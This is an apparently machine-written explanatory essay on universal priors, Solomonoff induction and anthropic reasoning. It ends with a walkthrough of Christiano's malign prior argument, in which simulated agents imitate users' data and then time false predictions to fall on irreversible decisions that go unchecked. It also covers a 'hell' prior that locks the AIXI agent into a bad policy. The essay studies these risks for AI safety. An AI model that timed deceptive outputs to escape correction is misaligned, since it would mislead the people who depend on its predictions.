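# Written-down priors that miss anthropic and logical updates

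## What does a written-down prior guarantee, and what does it leave open?

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to hypotheses before it sees any data. Scientists usually choose a prior to suit a particular problem. But if a system has to learn about anything, nobody can choose its prior problem by problem, so someone must write it down in advance as a general rule. The best-known rule, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, weights every possible computer program by its length. Theorists still use it as a standard model of ideal induction.

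A written-down prior can differ from the beliefs a reasonable agent would hold. It doesn't account for the fact that an agent exists and is using it, and it doesn't change when people prove new theorems. The theorist Paul Christiano and others have argued that these omissions are dangerous. Some hypotheses in the prior describe reasoners who do take such facts into account, and Christiano argues that these hypotheses could outweigh the intended ones and steer the predictions. How worrying that is depends heavily on what the prior guarantees.

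### Bayes' rule and bits

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates the choice of a prior with a drawer that holds two types of coin. One type lands heads a third of the time, and the other two thirds of the time. A person who draws a coin and knows nothing else has no reason to favour either type, so she gives each a probability of 1/2.

Bayes' rule then determines what she should believe after some tosses. She multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed tosses under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. Three heads in a row have probability 1/27 with the first type of coin and 8/27 with the second, so her new probabilities are 1/9 and 8/9. To predict the next toss, she averages over both types without having to decide which one she holds: 1/9 × 1/3 + 8/9 × 2/3 = 17/27, or about 63 per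 cent for heads. Statisticians call such an average a mixture.

Suppose she had started with only one chance in 1,024 for the coin that favours heads. Each head doubles the odds on that coin, because 2/3 is twice 1/3, so it takes ten heads in a row to bring the two types level. A factor of two is one bit, so the coin began ten bits behind and each head supplied one bit of evidence for it. In general, a hypothesis that starts k bits behind another has 2^−k times its weight, and the data must supply k bits in its favour before it catches up.

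### The universal prior

Treating hypotheses equally is easy when there are two, but it stops working when there are infinitely many. A learner who spreads probability evenly over all possible biases of a coin has not spread it evenly over the square roots of those biases, and nothing in the problem favours one description over the other. Hutter points out that an even spread also gives zero probability to an exact general law such as "all ravens are black", and no number of black ravens can then raise that probability.

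Solomonoff's way out was to give some weight to every computable hypothesis. Take a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, including a simulation of any other computer. Feed it random bits by tossing a fair coin for each one. A particular program of length ℓ then comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. Some programs make the machine print an output that begins with the observed string x. Adding up their weights gives the prior probability of x:

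M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

"Minimal" means that the machine has read no more of its input than it needed in order to print x, which stops the sum from counting the same program twice. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to programs. Those that contradict the data drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. (Some programs loop forever without printing another bit, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one. Theorists repair this by rescaling.)

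### Dominance and the loss bound

The main selling point of the universal prior is a property that theorists call dominance. Write P for the universal prior. For every computable probability distribution Q there is a constant c greater than zero such that

P(x) ≥ c·Q(x) for all x.

This holds because P is, up to a constant factor, a mixture that includes Q, and the other components can only add to the total. If the shortest program for Q has k bits, then c is roughly 2^−k.

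To turn this into a promise about predictions, score a predictor by its log loss: for each bit, minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came. A fifty-fifty guess costs one bit, a correct certainty costs nothing, and giving the truth one chance in a thousand costs about ten bits. The probability of a whole string is the product of the successive predictions, so the losses add up to −log2 P(x). Taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality gives

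−log2 P(x) ≤ −log2 Q(x) − log2 c.

P's total loss therefore exceeds Q's by at most −log2 c bits, however long the string. Hutter derives a matching bound on how far the predictions stray from the true probabilities, and shows that no other reasonable computable weighting gives an essentially better bound.

A prior can cover every program and still lack this property. *Lambda Calculus Prior* sketches a prior over expressions of the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express any computation, and conjectures that it has only a multiplicative bound. Its loss could then be a fixed multiple of Q's loss, so the gap between them would keep growing as long as Q kept losing. The post doesn't prove that the stronger property fails, and commenters proposed other constructions that might restore it.

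### What 10,000 bits will buy

Suppose the best predictor for some job needs a program of 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte. The constant c is then about 2^−10,000, and the universal prior may lose up to 10,000 bits more than that predictor. That loss hardly matters over a trillion predictions, but the bound gives no useful protection over a short run of decisive ones. If the best predictor is always right, the universal prior could give the truth a probability of one in a thousand on a thousand separate occasions and still be within the bound. Someone who needs twenty predictions, each for a decision she cannot reverse, could get all twenty this badly wrong and lose only about 200 bits.

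The bound also limits only the sum of the losses, not when they occur. Hutter acknowledges that after a fixed number of observations, the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance".

Hutter also gives a bound on future errors, which partly answers this problem. After n observations, the remaining errors are limited by the complexity of the true process given the data so far, plus the complexity of n, where complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the thing in question. His example is a stream that repeats a single picture of a million bits. The total bound allows a million errors, but after the picture has appeared once, the future bound allows only a handful. A rich history can therefore shrink the 10,000 bits a great deal.

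The term for n remains, however. Consider a program that copies the true process up to step n and then prints something else. It needs a description of n and a few extra instructions, and no data from before step n can count against it. For n around a million, the description takes less than thirty bits, give or take a constant that depends on the machine. A round number such as 2^20 takes far fewer, so the universal prior gives a higher probability to a break in the pattern at step 2^20 than at a comparable random step. This ordinarily matters little, because a program thirty bits longer than the correct one has about a billionth of its weight. It would matter if some program that departs from the pattern at the decisive moment were shorter than the correct one.

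### Which machine, and who can run it?

Program length depends on the machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length, so changing machines alters the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant. But that constant can be as large as you like. The short program might be "all emeralds are green" on one machine and "emeralds are green until next year and blue afterwards" on another. The standard reply is that the differences disappear as data accumulate. Hutter grants that predictions for sequences shorter than the translator can be arbitrary, but adds that one can place our whole stock of scientific knowledge before the new data, and predictions from a string that long depend much less on the machine.

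Nobody can compute the universal prior either, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print x, and no algorithm can determine this for every program that is still running. The standard reply is that we can approximate it, since running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards the true value. Solomonoff thought the prior could still serve as a "Gold Standard" for induction systems.

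Each reply is reasonable alone, but a defender cannot easily use both, because nobody can run the universal prior and its computable approximations lose the guarantee of convergence. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any computable predictor which obeys the probability axioms gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A program can generate such a sequence by computing which bit the predictor favours at each step and printing the other one. The predictor then never gives the next bit more than an even chance, although a definite rule generates the whole sequence. Two approximations to the universal prior can fail on different sequences, and then no theorem guarantees that they will ever agree. One of them may even give a positive probability to their moving towards maximal disagreement on shared evidence.

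It is doubtful that a physical agent could hold uncomputable probabilities, so one doesn't easily escape the dilemma by treating the approximations as tools for estimating them. The dilemma therefore seriously undermines the idea that the universal prior is the one objective starting point for inquiry. It is less of a problem for using the prior as a theoretical example, provided one remembers that the strong form of the guarantee applies only to something no one can build.

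### When the learner acts

The guarantees so far are for a learner that only watches and predicts, and they get much weaker once it acts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, an idealised agent that puts a universal prior over environments and takes whichever action has the highest expected future reward. They prove that a badly chosen universal prior can lock AIXI into almost any behaviour.

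Leike and Hutter start with any computable policy, however foolish, and an ordinary universal mixture of environments. They then define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has positive weight, so the new prior counts as universal.

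While the agent obeys the policy, the two components predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never shifts weight from one to the other. If it deviates, it can expect a reward of at most ε/(1+ε), on a scale from 0 to 1. If the policy's expected reward is more than ε, obeying is the only optimal choice, so the agent obeys and never sees evidence that the threat was empty. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, but it sticks with a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

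The result is striking because the prior has changed so little. With ε at one in a thousand, a passive predictor that switched to the bad prior would lose at most about eleven extra bits over all time, but an acting agent can lose reward at every step forever. The predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it keeps getting evidence that corrects its mistakes. The agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its beliefs about other actions can go untested indefinitely.

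Leike and Hutter built this prior to be bad, and they regard the machine behind it as unnatural. The theorem shows that universality doesn't rule out a bad prior, but it doesn't show that a sensible machine would produce one. An agent that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at predicting sequences, because no threat of later punishment can deter it. Agents also escape the prior's effects in certain environments where no mistake is permanent, if they look far enough ahead. Extra exploration helps more generally, but the agent must then try things it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

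### The two missing updates

The *anthropic update* is the change in belief warranted by the fact that one exists and is in a position to ask. If two trains leave a station each morning, one with 190 passengers and the other with 10, a passenger who forgets which train she boarded should be about 95 per cent confident that she is on the crowded one. Only half of the trains are crowded, but most passengers are on a crowded train. Philosophers disagree about the rules for harder cases. In the debate on universal priors, the update is on the fact that someone is using this very prior for a decision that matters. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a typical set-up, in which people ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will say after a year of thought, so that they can have the answer early. Weighting programs by length does not include the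 anthropic update.

The *logical update* is the change in belief warranted by learning a theorem or the result of a computation. A shopper who can see every price on her receipt may still be unsure whether the total is above fifty pounds. When she adds up the prices, her belief changes, although she has learned nothing new about the shop. Standard probability theory cannot represent her uncertainty, since it assigns a probability of one to every logical consequence of what she knows. A written-down prior based on program length has a related defect, because a proof that bears on a hypothesis's credibility does not change the length of its program.

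A related puzzle in the philosophy of science is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity, which explains it, so how could the anomaly confirm the theory? Hutter replies that the universal prior includes every computable theory from the start, with a weight that does not depend on when anyone thinks of it. This answer works for an ideal reasoner, but real physicists had to find the theory and then calculate that it fits, and those discoveries changed what they ought to believe.

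### When is a prior wrong?

Data alone cannot show that a prior is wrong. If ten heads in a row follow a prior of one in 1,024, Bayes' rule just gives a new probability. But a prior can also be judged against the agent's own considered beliefs, meaning what she would think after taking into account everything she knows about her situation and everything she can work out. Suppose the owner of the drawer bought the coins herself, half of each type, and then wrote a program that starts from one in 1,024. Judged by her own considered beliefs, that prior is wrong by ten bits before anyone tosses a coin.

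This standard is personal, and it leaves room for a serious objection to Christiano. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* starts from the intuition that the universal prior assigns probabilities correctly. If it gives real weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators will interfere, then perhaps we should too, and the prior is not in error. The post later partly retracts this view, but the initial intuition is still a fair challenge, because anyone who calls the prior wrong has to say which considered belief it contradicts.

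The size of an error in the prior matters less than whether evidence can correct it. The owner of the coins needs only ten heads to correct her mistake. But when two hypotheses make the same predictions about every observation up to the moment of decision, no data can correct their relative weights, and the choice depends entirely on the weights written down at the start.

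## What should an agent conclude from its own existence and position?

The passenger who forgot which train she boarded had an easy problem, because both trains ran that morning and she could count the people on each. The problem is harder when the number of people depends on something she doesn't know. If a coin toss decides whether the world contains one person in her position or a thousand, is finding herself there evidence about how the coin landed?

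Bayes' rule alone cannot tell an agent what to conclude from its own existence and position. The rule needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and the hypotheses describe what the world is like. "I am here now" locates the agent within a world. The closest description of the world itself is "someone is in this situation", which may be certain under every hypothesis, in which case conditioning on it changes nothing. To use the rest of its evidence, the agent needs hypotheses that specify both a world and a position in it, which philosophers call centred worlds. A prior over worlds doesn't determine how to divide probability among the positions in a world, or whether a world with more positions should get more probability. That takes an extra rule, and people disagree about which one.

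### Sleeping Beauty

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they also erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the whole plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

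Neal (2006) sets out both usual answers in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. The philosopher David Lewis argued for 1/2. He reasoned that Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday and already knew she would wake up whatever happened, so she learns nothing new when she wakes.

The philosopher Adam Elga argued that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/3. If the experimenters repeat the procedure many times, a third of the wakings follow heads. His other argument supposes that someone tells Beauty it is Monday. She is then in the same position as anyone else guessing how a fair coin lands, so she should give heads 1/2. But if she had given heads 1/2 before hearing the day, Bayes' rule would now raise it to 2/3, because Monday was certain after heads and only an even chance after tails. The experimenters could even put off the toss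 until Monday night without affecting the problem, and Beauty would then be two-thirds confident that a fair coin nobody has tossed yet will land heads.

Thirders, the people who side with Elga, also appeal to betting. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can accept a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. If she assigns heads a probability of 1/2, she expects to lose 50 cents, so she declines. If she assigns it 1/3, she expects to gain 33 cents, so she accepts, and over many repetitions she makes money because she wins the bet twice each time the coin lands tails.

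That last clause is the weak point. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, observes that the frequency of heads is 1/3 if you count wakings and 1/2 if you count experiments, and the idea of a frequency doesn't determine which to count. The bets have a similar ambiguity. A halfer who treats her choice as settling what she does at both wakings will see an even chance of winning $4 or losing $3, so she will accept too. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a thirder always maximises her overall expected payout, and a halfer sometimes fails to, if the payoffs from separate decisions add up and Beauty counts only what each decision causes. The paper starts from a more complex game designed by the philosopher Shaw, who argues that the thirder chooses wrongly in it and the halfer rightly.

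Neal has a better argument, which involves no bets. Suppose a Prince shares the room with Beauty and wakes on both days however the coin lands, again without any memory of Monday. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he can use ordinary conditioning. He had an even chance of seeing this after heads and was certain to see it after tails, so he gives heads a probability of 1/3. Beauty knows everything he knows and can follow his reasoning. A halfer can reply that the Prince might have found Beauty asleep, whereas she could never have found herself asleep. But it would be odd for two people who have pooled all their information to still disagree about the coin.

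Neal also gives a version without amnesia. A sailor who knows a woman in each of two ports tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he will have only one child, with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. A child of his who knows all this, but hasn't seen the guidebook, should reason that her mother was certain to have a child after tails and had an even chance of being chosen after heads. The probability of heads is therefore 1/3 again, which gives her a two-thirds chance of having a half-sibling, and here the answer seems hard to dispute.

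### Three rules, one coin

Thirders face a problem because the general rule behind 1/3 gives startling results in other cases. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a world w. Let N(w) be the number of observers in w who belong to the *reference class*, the group from which you regard yourself as a random draw, and let n(w) be the number of those observers who have the same evidence as you. Each of the three leading rules gives every world the following weight, and you then rescale the weights under that rule to sum to 1.

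- The self-sampling assumption: P(w) × n(w)/N(w). You reason as if you were a random member of the reference class in whichever world is real.
- The self-indication assumption: P(w) × n(w). You reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers who might exist.
- Full non-indexical conditioning, which is Neal's own rule: P(w) × the probability that w contains at least one observer with exactly your memories.

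(Writers differ over the second name. Armstrong uses it as here, while Neal uses it for the separate step of multiplying by N(w), which turns the first formula into the second.)

Suppose a fair coin toss creates one observer on heads and 1,024 on tails, each in an identical room. If the reference class contains only these observers, n(w) equals N(w) in both worlds, so self-sampling leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. Self-indication weights tails 1,024 times as heavily as heads, which lowers the probability of heads to 1/1,025, a difference of ten bits in log odds.

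Neal's rule depends on how likely any one observer is to have exactly your memories. Call this probability ε. The chance that somebody has them is ε after heads and 1 − (1 − ε)^1,024 after tails, so

P(heads) = ε / (ε + 1 − (1 − ε)^1,024).

Neal assumes that ε is tiny because, even in identical rooms, a fly may crawl up one wall and down another, and people's heart rates differ. The second chance is then very nearly 1,024ε, and the probability of heads is about 1/1,025, as under self-indication. But if ε is 1/10, the probability of heads is about 1/11, and if the observers are exact copies, ε is 1 and the probability of heads is 1/2 again.

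The word "full" matters because conditioning on only part of what you remember can give a different answer. In another of Neal's examples, you are one of between 1 and 20 subjects in an experiment, with each number equally likely, and every subject tosses a coin three times. You get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject recorded that sequence, the probability that there are 20 subjects is about 0.069. If you condition on everything you remember, it is 20/210, or about 0.095. The figures differ because another subject could easily get the same three tosses, but almost certainly nobody else has all your memories. You also get the second figure by treating yourself as one recruit from a large pool.

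Each rule has a well-known problem. Self-sampling depends on the reference class, and nobody has a convincing way to choose one. If we add a million people elsewhere to the class in the coin example, self-sampling gives heads a probability of about 1/1,024 instead of 1/2. It also leads to the Doomsday Argument. Suppose you think the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 10^11 or 10^14, and you know you are roughly the 60 billionth. Self-sampling over all humans makes your birth rank a thousand times more probable under the smaller total, so the probability of the larger one falls from 1/2 to about 1/1,000. Neal is surely right that it is absurd for a decision about who counts as human to affect a forecast about colonising the galaxy.

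Self-indication avoids the Doomsday Argument, since each of the two futures contains exactly one person with your birth rank. But it has its own problem, which Nick Bostrom illustrates with the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Two cosmological theories fit the ordinary evidence equally well, but one predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the other ten. A philosopher who accepts self-indication favours the first theory by a trillion to one, about forty bits, before anyone does an experiment. He would then think almost any result against that theory was more likely due to fraud or bad luck than to the theory being false. Neal accepts this kind of reasoning when the theories disagree about how densely observers fill a universe of a given size. When they disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks the thought experiment is too extreme to support a clear conclusion.

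Tomasik's own rule also needs that caution. He notes in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that it works well in small finite cases but runs into problems in a large enough multiverse. In a vast universe, somebody almost certainly has your exact memories, perhaps through a freak accident, whichever theory is true. The evidence then has a probability close to one under every theory, so it can no longer favour any of them.

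### Asking the universal prior

Perhaps no separate rule is needed. In the late 1990s Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested on a mailing list using the universal prior to assign probabilities to observers as well as worlds. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) developed the idea, which is usually called UDASSA, short for the universal distribution (another name for the universal prior) and the absolute self-selection assumption, which applies that prior to an observer's experience at a given moment.

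Its supporters usually picture the shortest program for an experience as having two parts. One simulates a universe, and the other finds an observer inside it and prints what she observes. Every extra bit in either part halves the experience's weight. A participant in the discussion of *The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information, and Solomonoff induction* notes that pointing to one of n equally likely places takes at least log₂ n bits on average. Locating each of the 1,024 observers after tails therefore takes about ten more bits than locating the single observer after heads. Each has about 1/1,024 of the single observer's weight, so together they weigh about as much as she does, and the probability of heads stays at about 1/2.

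This calculation assumes that the program needs no bits to locate the lone observer. Suppose instead that the building always has 1,024 numbered rooms, and that after heads the experimenters put their one observer in a room chosen at random. If the program locates people by room number, it needs about ten bits in either case. All 1,025 possible observers then have about the same weight, and heads gets a probability of 1/1,025. The universal prior can thus match either of the two main rules, depending on how programs locate observers. This may be why its users disagree about what it implies. *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher* treats it as opposed to the philosopher's trillion-to-one confidence, but a commenter on it argues that the prior supports the thirder position.

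The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is open to the universal prior as a model of ideal reasoning, but he doubts that it helps much with anthropic questions. He grants that it has a real advantage in handling infinities. Nobody can spread probability evenly over infinitely many observers, and self-indication breaks down even when only the expected number is infinite. Weights that shrink as descriptions get longer, as the universal prior's do, can add up to a finite total.

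The drawback is that some observers count for more than others merely because they are easier to describe. Carlsmith illustrates this with a toy machine that finds people by room number and divides their weight by three for every extra binary digit. Suppose someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, and remembers neither waking during the other. Each time, she should be 75 per cent confident that she is in room 1. She should therefore accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, because its expected value seems to be $5. But she accepts it in both rooms, so she loses $40 every time the experiment is repeated. Carlsmith sees no reason to expect to walk out of room 1 three times in four, and it's difficult to think of one.

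He objects that we have almost no idea what the shortest program would use, and he doesn't claim that it would really use room numbers. We don't know that it would separate into a universe and a pointer, and the answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. He suspects that people who say the universal prior agrees with their favourite anthropic view are mostly guessing.

Carlsmith also asks why he is not a quark. The program's physics simulation already has to track particles, so reading out a particle's history should take few extra bits, while picking out an observer seems to require a complicated, high-level concept. Before looking at one's own experience, then, one would expect to be something much simpler than a person. He isn't sure this is a further objection, since self-sampling and self-indication also assume that we are observers. I think it has more force against UDASSA,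 because its supporters offer it as a general account of which experiences to expect. They can rule out being quarks after looking at their own experience, but UDASSA's prediction was still poor.

Dai himself gave up the view. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and throws a ten-sided die. If it shows 0, he makes 90 duplicates of you. You must then guess whether it showed 0, and if you are right he will support your family. If you count copies, you should be 91 per cent confident that it showed 0. But all the copies give the same answer, and "no" helps your family nine times out of ten, so you should say "no". Dai concludes that you should decide by the probability of the outcomes you care about rather than by the number of copies of you.

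Finney replied that most people would make the same choice even when they agreed they were probably in the larger group. This seems right to me, because the example shows that a self-locating belief needn't guide a decision, not that the belief is false. When Dai reposted the argument in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a commenter added that the universal prior might not give 91 per cent, because the log₂ 90 bits needed to specify a duplicate would cancel out the number of duplicates.

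*against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai, 2007) raises objections that don't depend on the die. There are infinitely many universal machines, and nobody knows what could make one of them the right one. Computable structures are also a small part of mathematics, so a prior restricted to them rules out possibilities we have no way to exclude. Dai worried that someone would program UDASSA into an AI, which could then never accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He came to think the weights might simply express how much a person cares about different outcomes.

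### Leaving the update out

If the weights express care, an agent may not need self-locating probabilities. Dai later developed updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best from the start and follows it without updating on where she finds herself. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory applies this approach to cases like Sleeping Beauty. It uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, the agent's preferences, and the fact that identical copies make identical choices.

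Suppose that at each waking Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she works out the highest price she would want her later selves to pay. If she adds up the welfare of all her selves, buying at £x is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she takes the average instead, it is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x, which is positive when x is below 1/2. The adder bets like a thirder and the averager like a halfer, although both use the same probabilities. With 1,024 observers after tails, the adder would pay up to £1,024/1,025 and the averager still only 50p.

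In this theory, the reference class problem becomes a question of whom the agent cares about. If the averager also cares about many other people, the extra copy of Beauty after tails barely changes the population size. Averaging then works almost like adding, and her highest price rises towards £2/3. Selfish agents' bets depend on what they count as themselves. Someone who identifies with one particular body bets like a thirder, while someone who identifies with whichever psychologically identical person exists after heads bets like a halfer.

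*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* tries to recover a more objective account of these probabilities. Suppose that each day there is one chance in eleven that somebody will turn you into 100 copies, and otherwise nothing happens. Before each round, you choose either a dollar for every copy if the copying happens or a dollar for yourself if it doesn't. Everybody then keeps their memories and plays again. Self-indication puts the odds at ten to one in favour of copying, because there are a hundred observers on that branch, while self-sampling puts them at ten to one against.

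The post considers an updateless agent who values each copy's welfare by the average of the weights the two rules assign to that copy. After several rounds, those who remember mostly being copied bet on more copying, and those who remember mostly being left alone bet against it. The agent's values explain these bets, though each group seems to have learned which rule is true. Someone who remembers a lot of copying can mainly affect later copies to whom self-indication gives a high weight, so she bets as that rule recommends. Agents who value their copies in other ways would seem to learn other lessons, including some that break Bayes' rule. The post concedes that one cannot tell, from a neutral standpoint, what the agent is learning.

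In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) draws the more sceptical conclusion that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign purely self-locating probabilities, and that for practical purposes they only encode our goals. That may go too far, given how natural the child's answer is in the sailor example. But there is no agreed rule for writing the anthropic update into a prior, and the main candidates differ by ten bits over a single coin. Most of them treat existence as some kind of evidence. Self-indication favours worlds with more observers like you, Neal's rule usually does the same, and even self-sampling gives no weight to a world with nobody in your situation. Under the universal prior, all this depends on the shortest way of reading an observer out of a simulated universe, and nothing accounts for the narrower fact that someone is using the prior for a decision that matters.

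## How can simulated agents gain weight in a prior that ignores its own use?

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that this omission could let agents in simulated universes control the predictions. He thinks that if people use the universal prior for an important decision, most of its weight may end up on programs that simulate other universes, where agents have worked out that someone is using the prior and want to influence the result. Researchers call a prior malign if agents with other aims control a large share of the predictions that matter. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts on the argument and its variations.

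Christiano imagines people with unlimited computing time who connect a camera to an AI, condition the universal prior on the bits it records, and use the predictions to make economically significant decisions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) uses a similar case, predicting what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then pick out the typing. These are direct hypotheses, because they describe the world itself. An indirect hypothesis would simulate a different universe whose inhabitants study ours and predict the typing themselves. The universal prior penalizes a program for its length but not its running time, so the extra layer of simulation reduces a hypothesis's weight only if it takes more bits to write down.

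### From a short program to a false prediction

The argument starts with a universe that is easy to describe. Xu suggests Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Christiano expects that some universes with very short programs would eventually produce consequentialists, agents that act on their preferences about outcomes, and that these agents would spread and come to control most of their universe. The program doesn't have to describe the agents, only the laws, a starting pattern and an output channel, which is the rule for reading bits out of the simulation, such as printing the state of one particular cell every thousand steps.

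The inhabitants study their physics and discover that it has a very short program on a certain kind of machine. They have also studied how civilisations in general define universal priors. In a story Christiano later told to illustrate this, the agents' entire physics is a Turing machine (a simple theoretical model of a computer) with 22 states, and perhaps one civilisation in a million bases its prior on such machines. The agents don't find Turing machines especially natural or profound, so when they discover that their own universe is a tiny Turing machine, they take it as a clue that they may matter mainly as part of somebody's prior.

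The universal prior is a mathematical object whose probabilities depend on what each program would print if someone ran it, so simulated agents can gain weight in it even if nobody runs their universe. Christiano imagines users who reason about the prior without simulating everything in it. He grants that this raises a hard question in decision theory, because the agents have a reason to act only if the users' conclusions depend in the right way on what the agents do.

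The agents next look for output channels. They can't observe which rule reads out their universe, so they list the shortest rules and try to control whatever those rules would read. In the Game of Life, they might take over the cells that were on at the start. Elsewhere, they might cause the most energetic events in their universe or arrange matter in star-sized clumps. They can use many channels at once. Critics doubt that agents could do this with any precision. Christiano replies that the direct hypothesis also needs an output rule, and that a rule that finds one camera on one planet is very complicated.

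A channel that starts at the first moment will have printed a great many bits before anyone evolves to control it. A rule that starts reading very late avoids this and can be nearly as short, because, as Xu points out, some large numbers have short descriptions. A rule could also wait for a trigger, such as a pattern that would never occur naturally, so the inhabitants can think for as long as they like before they produce it. The direct program also has to specify a starting time, because the camera did not exist at the beginning of the universe.

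Once they have a channel, the agents search for places where people use the prior to make important decisions, and they send the data those people will see. Anyone who receives matching data will find that the agents' program predicts it well. Christiano expects that some agents would predict honestly forever, but that most would have an agenda and eventually distort a prediction to serve it. Xu gives the example of people who use the prior to decide which program to write and run next. A well-chosen false answer could lead them to run a program that serves the agents' values, or even one that recreates the agents in the users' universe.

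A program that switches from true to false predictions at step n normally has to include a description of n, which lowers its weight in the prior. Xu argues that a program containing simulated agents doesn't need this description, because the agents themselves work out when a lie would be worthwhile. The program loses weight only because its inhabitants might not be the sort who would try to lie.

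### Why imitation pays on average

Christiano's formal argument compares two distributions. Let p be the universal prior. Let q be the distribution of sequences that reach people who use p for important decisions. To draw a sequence from q, choose one of these people at random, giving more weight to those with more important decisions, and read off their data. If E_q stands for the average over sequences drawn in this way, then for any other distribution r,

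E_q[log2 q(x)] ≥ E_q[log2 r(x)].

No distribution r can have a lower average log loss than q on sequences drawn from q. Probabilities add up to one, so r can give some sequences more probability than q does only by giving others less.

Now suppose that the programs whose agents successfully imitate q have a total weight of w in the prior. After the data x, their share of the weight is w·q(x)/p(x). Averaged over users, the logarithm of this share is

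log2 w + E_q[log2 q(x) − log2 p(x)].

The second term is never negative and cannot fall as the sequences get longer, so on average the imitators' share can only grow as the data come in. Dominance limits this growth to −log2 w bits, because the imitators would then hold all the weight.

Suppose there are only two equally important users, one who sees an endless string of 0s and one who sees an endless string of 1s. Agents who imitate q give even odds on the first bit and then predict every later bit correctly. A program that guesses at random falls one bit further behind them at each step after the first. A program that always prints 0 beats them by one bit on the first user's string but fails completely on the second's.

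The direct hypothesis about our camera, like the program that always prints 0, is written for one user. It can beat q for that user even though nothing beats q on average. Christiano's inequality therefore doesn't determine whether the direct hypothesis beats q in our case. That depends on how many bits it takes to write a program specially for us.

The weight w must also count only the agents who succeed. Michael Cohen, a critic of the argument, accepts that universes with agents may have a high total weight but thinks very few of those agents would control their output and make it resemble q. The others drop out of the mixture, as does every other program that contradicts the data.

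### A ledger in bits

Vlad Mikulik's 2018 clarification reduces the argument to a comparison of program lengths. He suggests that, for some sequences, a program containing a reasoner who decides to produce the sequence may be shorter than any program that produces it in a way we would consider natural. Most of the sequence's prior probability then comes from the program with the reasoner. Mikulik finds it very plausible that such sequences exist, though he doubts that most sequences are like this. Christiano's evolved civilisations are one way for a short program to contain a reasoner, and they support the stronger claim that a false continuation of our camera's data could be about as probable as the true one.

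The following figures are illustrative. The forum author interstice estimates that the laws of our universe take a few hundred bits to specify, and that our position, the input method and our branch of quantum history probably take more than 10,000. The other figures are round numbers chosen to show the arithmetic.

| What the program must specify | Direct program | Program with agents |
|---|---:|---:|
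| Laws and starting state of the universe it runs | 300 | 300 |
| Rule for reading out the bits | 10,000 | 100 |
| Agents who want to do this (1 per cent of cases) | – | 6.6 |
| Our place within q | – | 100 |
| Total | 10,300 | 506.6 |

If one civilisation in a hundred would take up the project, the motive adds log2 100, or 6.6 bits. The last entry is the number of bits needed to get the agents to imitate our data rather than someone else's. If they choose evenly among 2^100 users (about 10^30), our sequence has one chance in 2^100 of being chosen, which adds 100 bits. Random noise in the camera is left out of the table because it adds the same number of bits for both programs.

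The program with agents is 9,793 bits shorter, which gives it about 10^2,948 times the weight. With so large a lead, the agents' motive hardly matters. Christiano points out that a civilisation could even commit to acting only some of the time. If its program has 1,000 times the weight of the direct program, acting half the time reduces the ratio to 500, and its share of the total falls only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent.

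The lead also limits how much the agents can lie. They could assign the truth a probability of one in a thousand about 980 times, losing ten bits each time, before a direct program that was always right caught up. A commenter on Xu's post objects that universal induction comes with guarantees, and that enough data must eventually remove any agents who distort predictions. Another commenter replies that the agents can save their lies for decisions on which no feedback arrives. The bit count supports this reply, since the agents may want to influence only a single irreversible decision.

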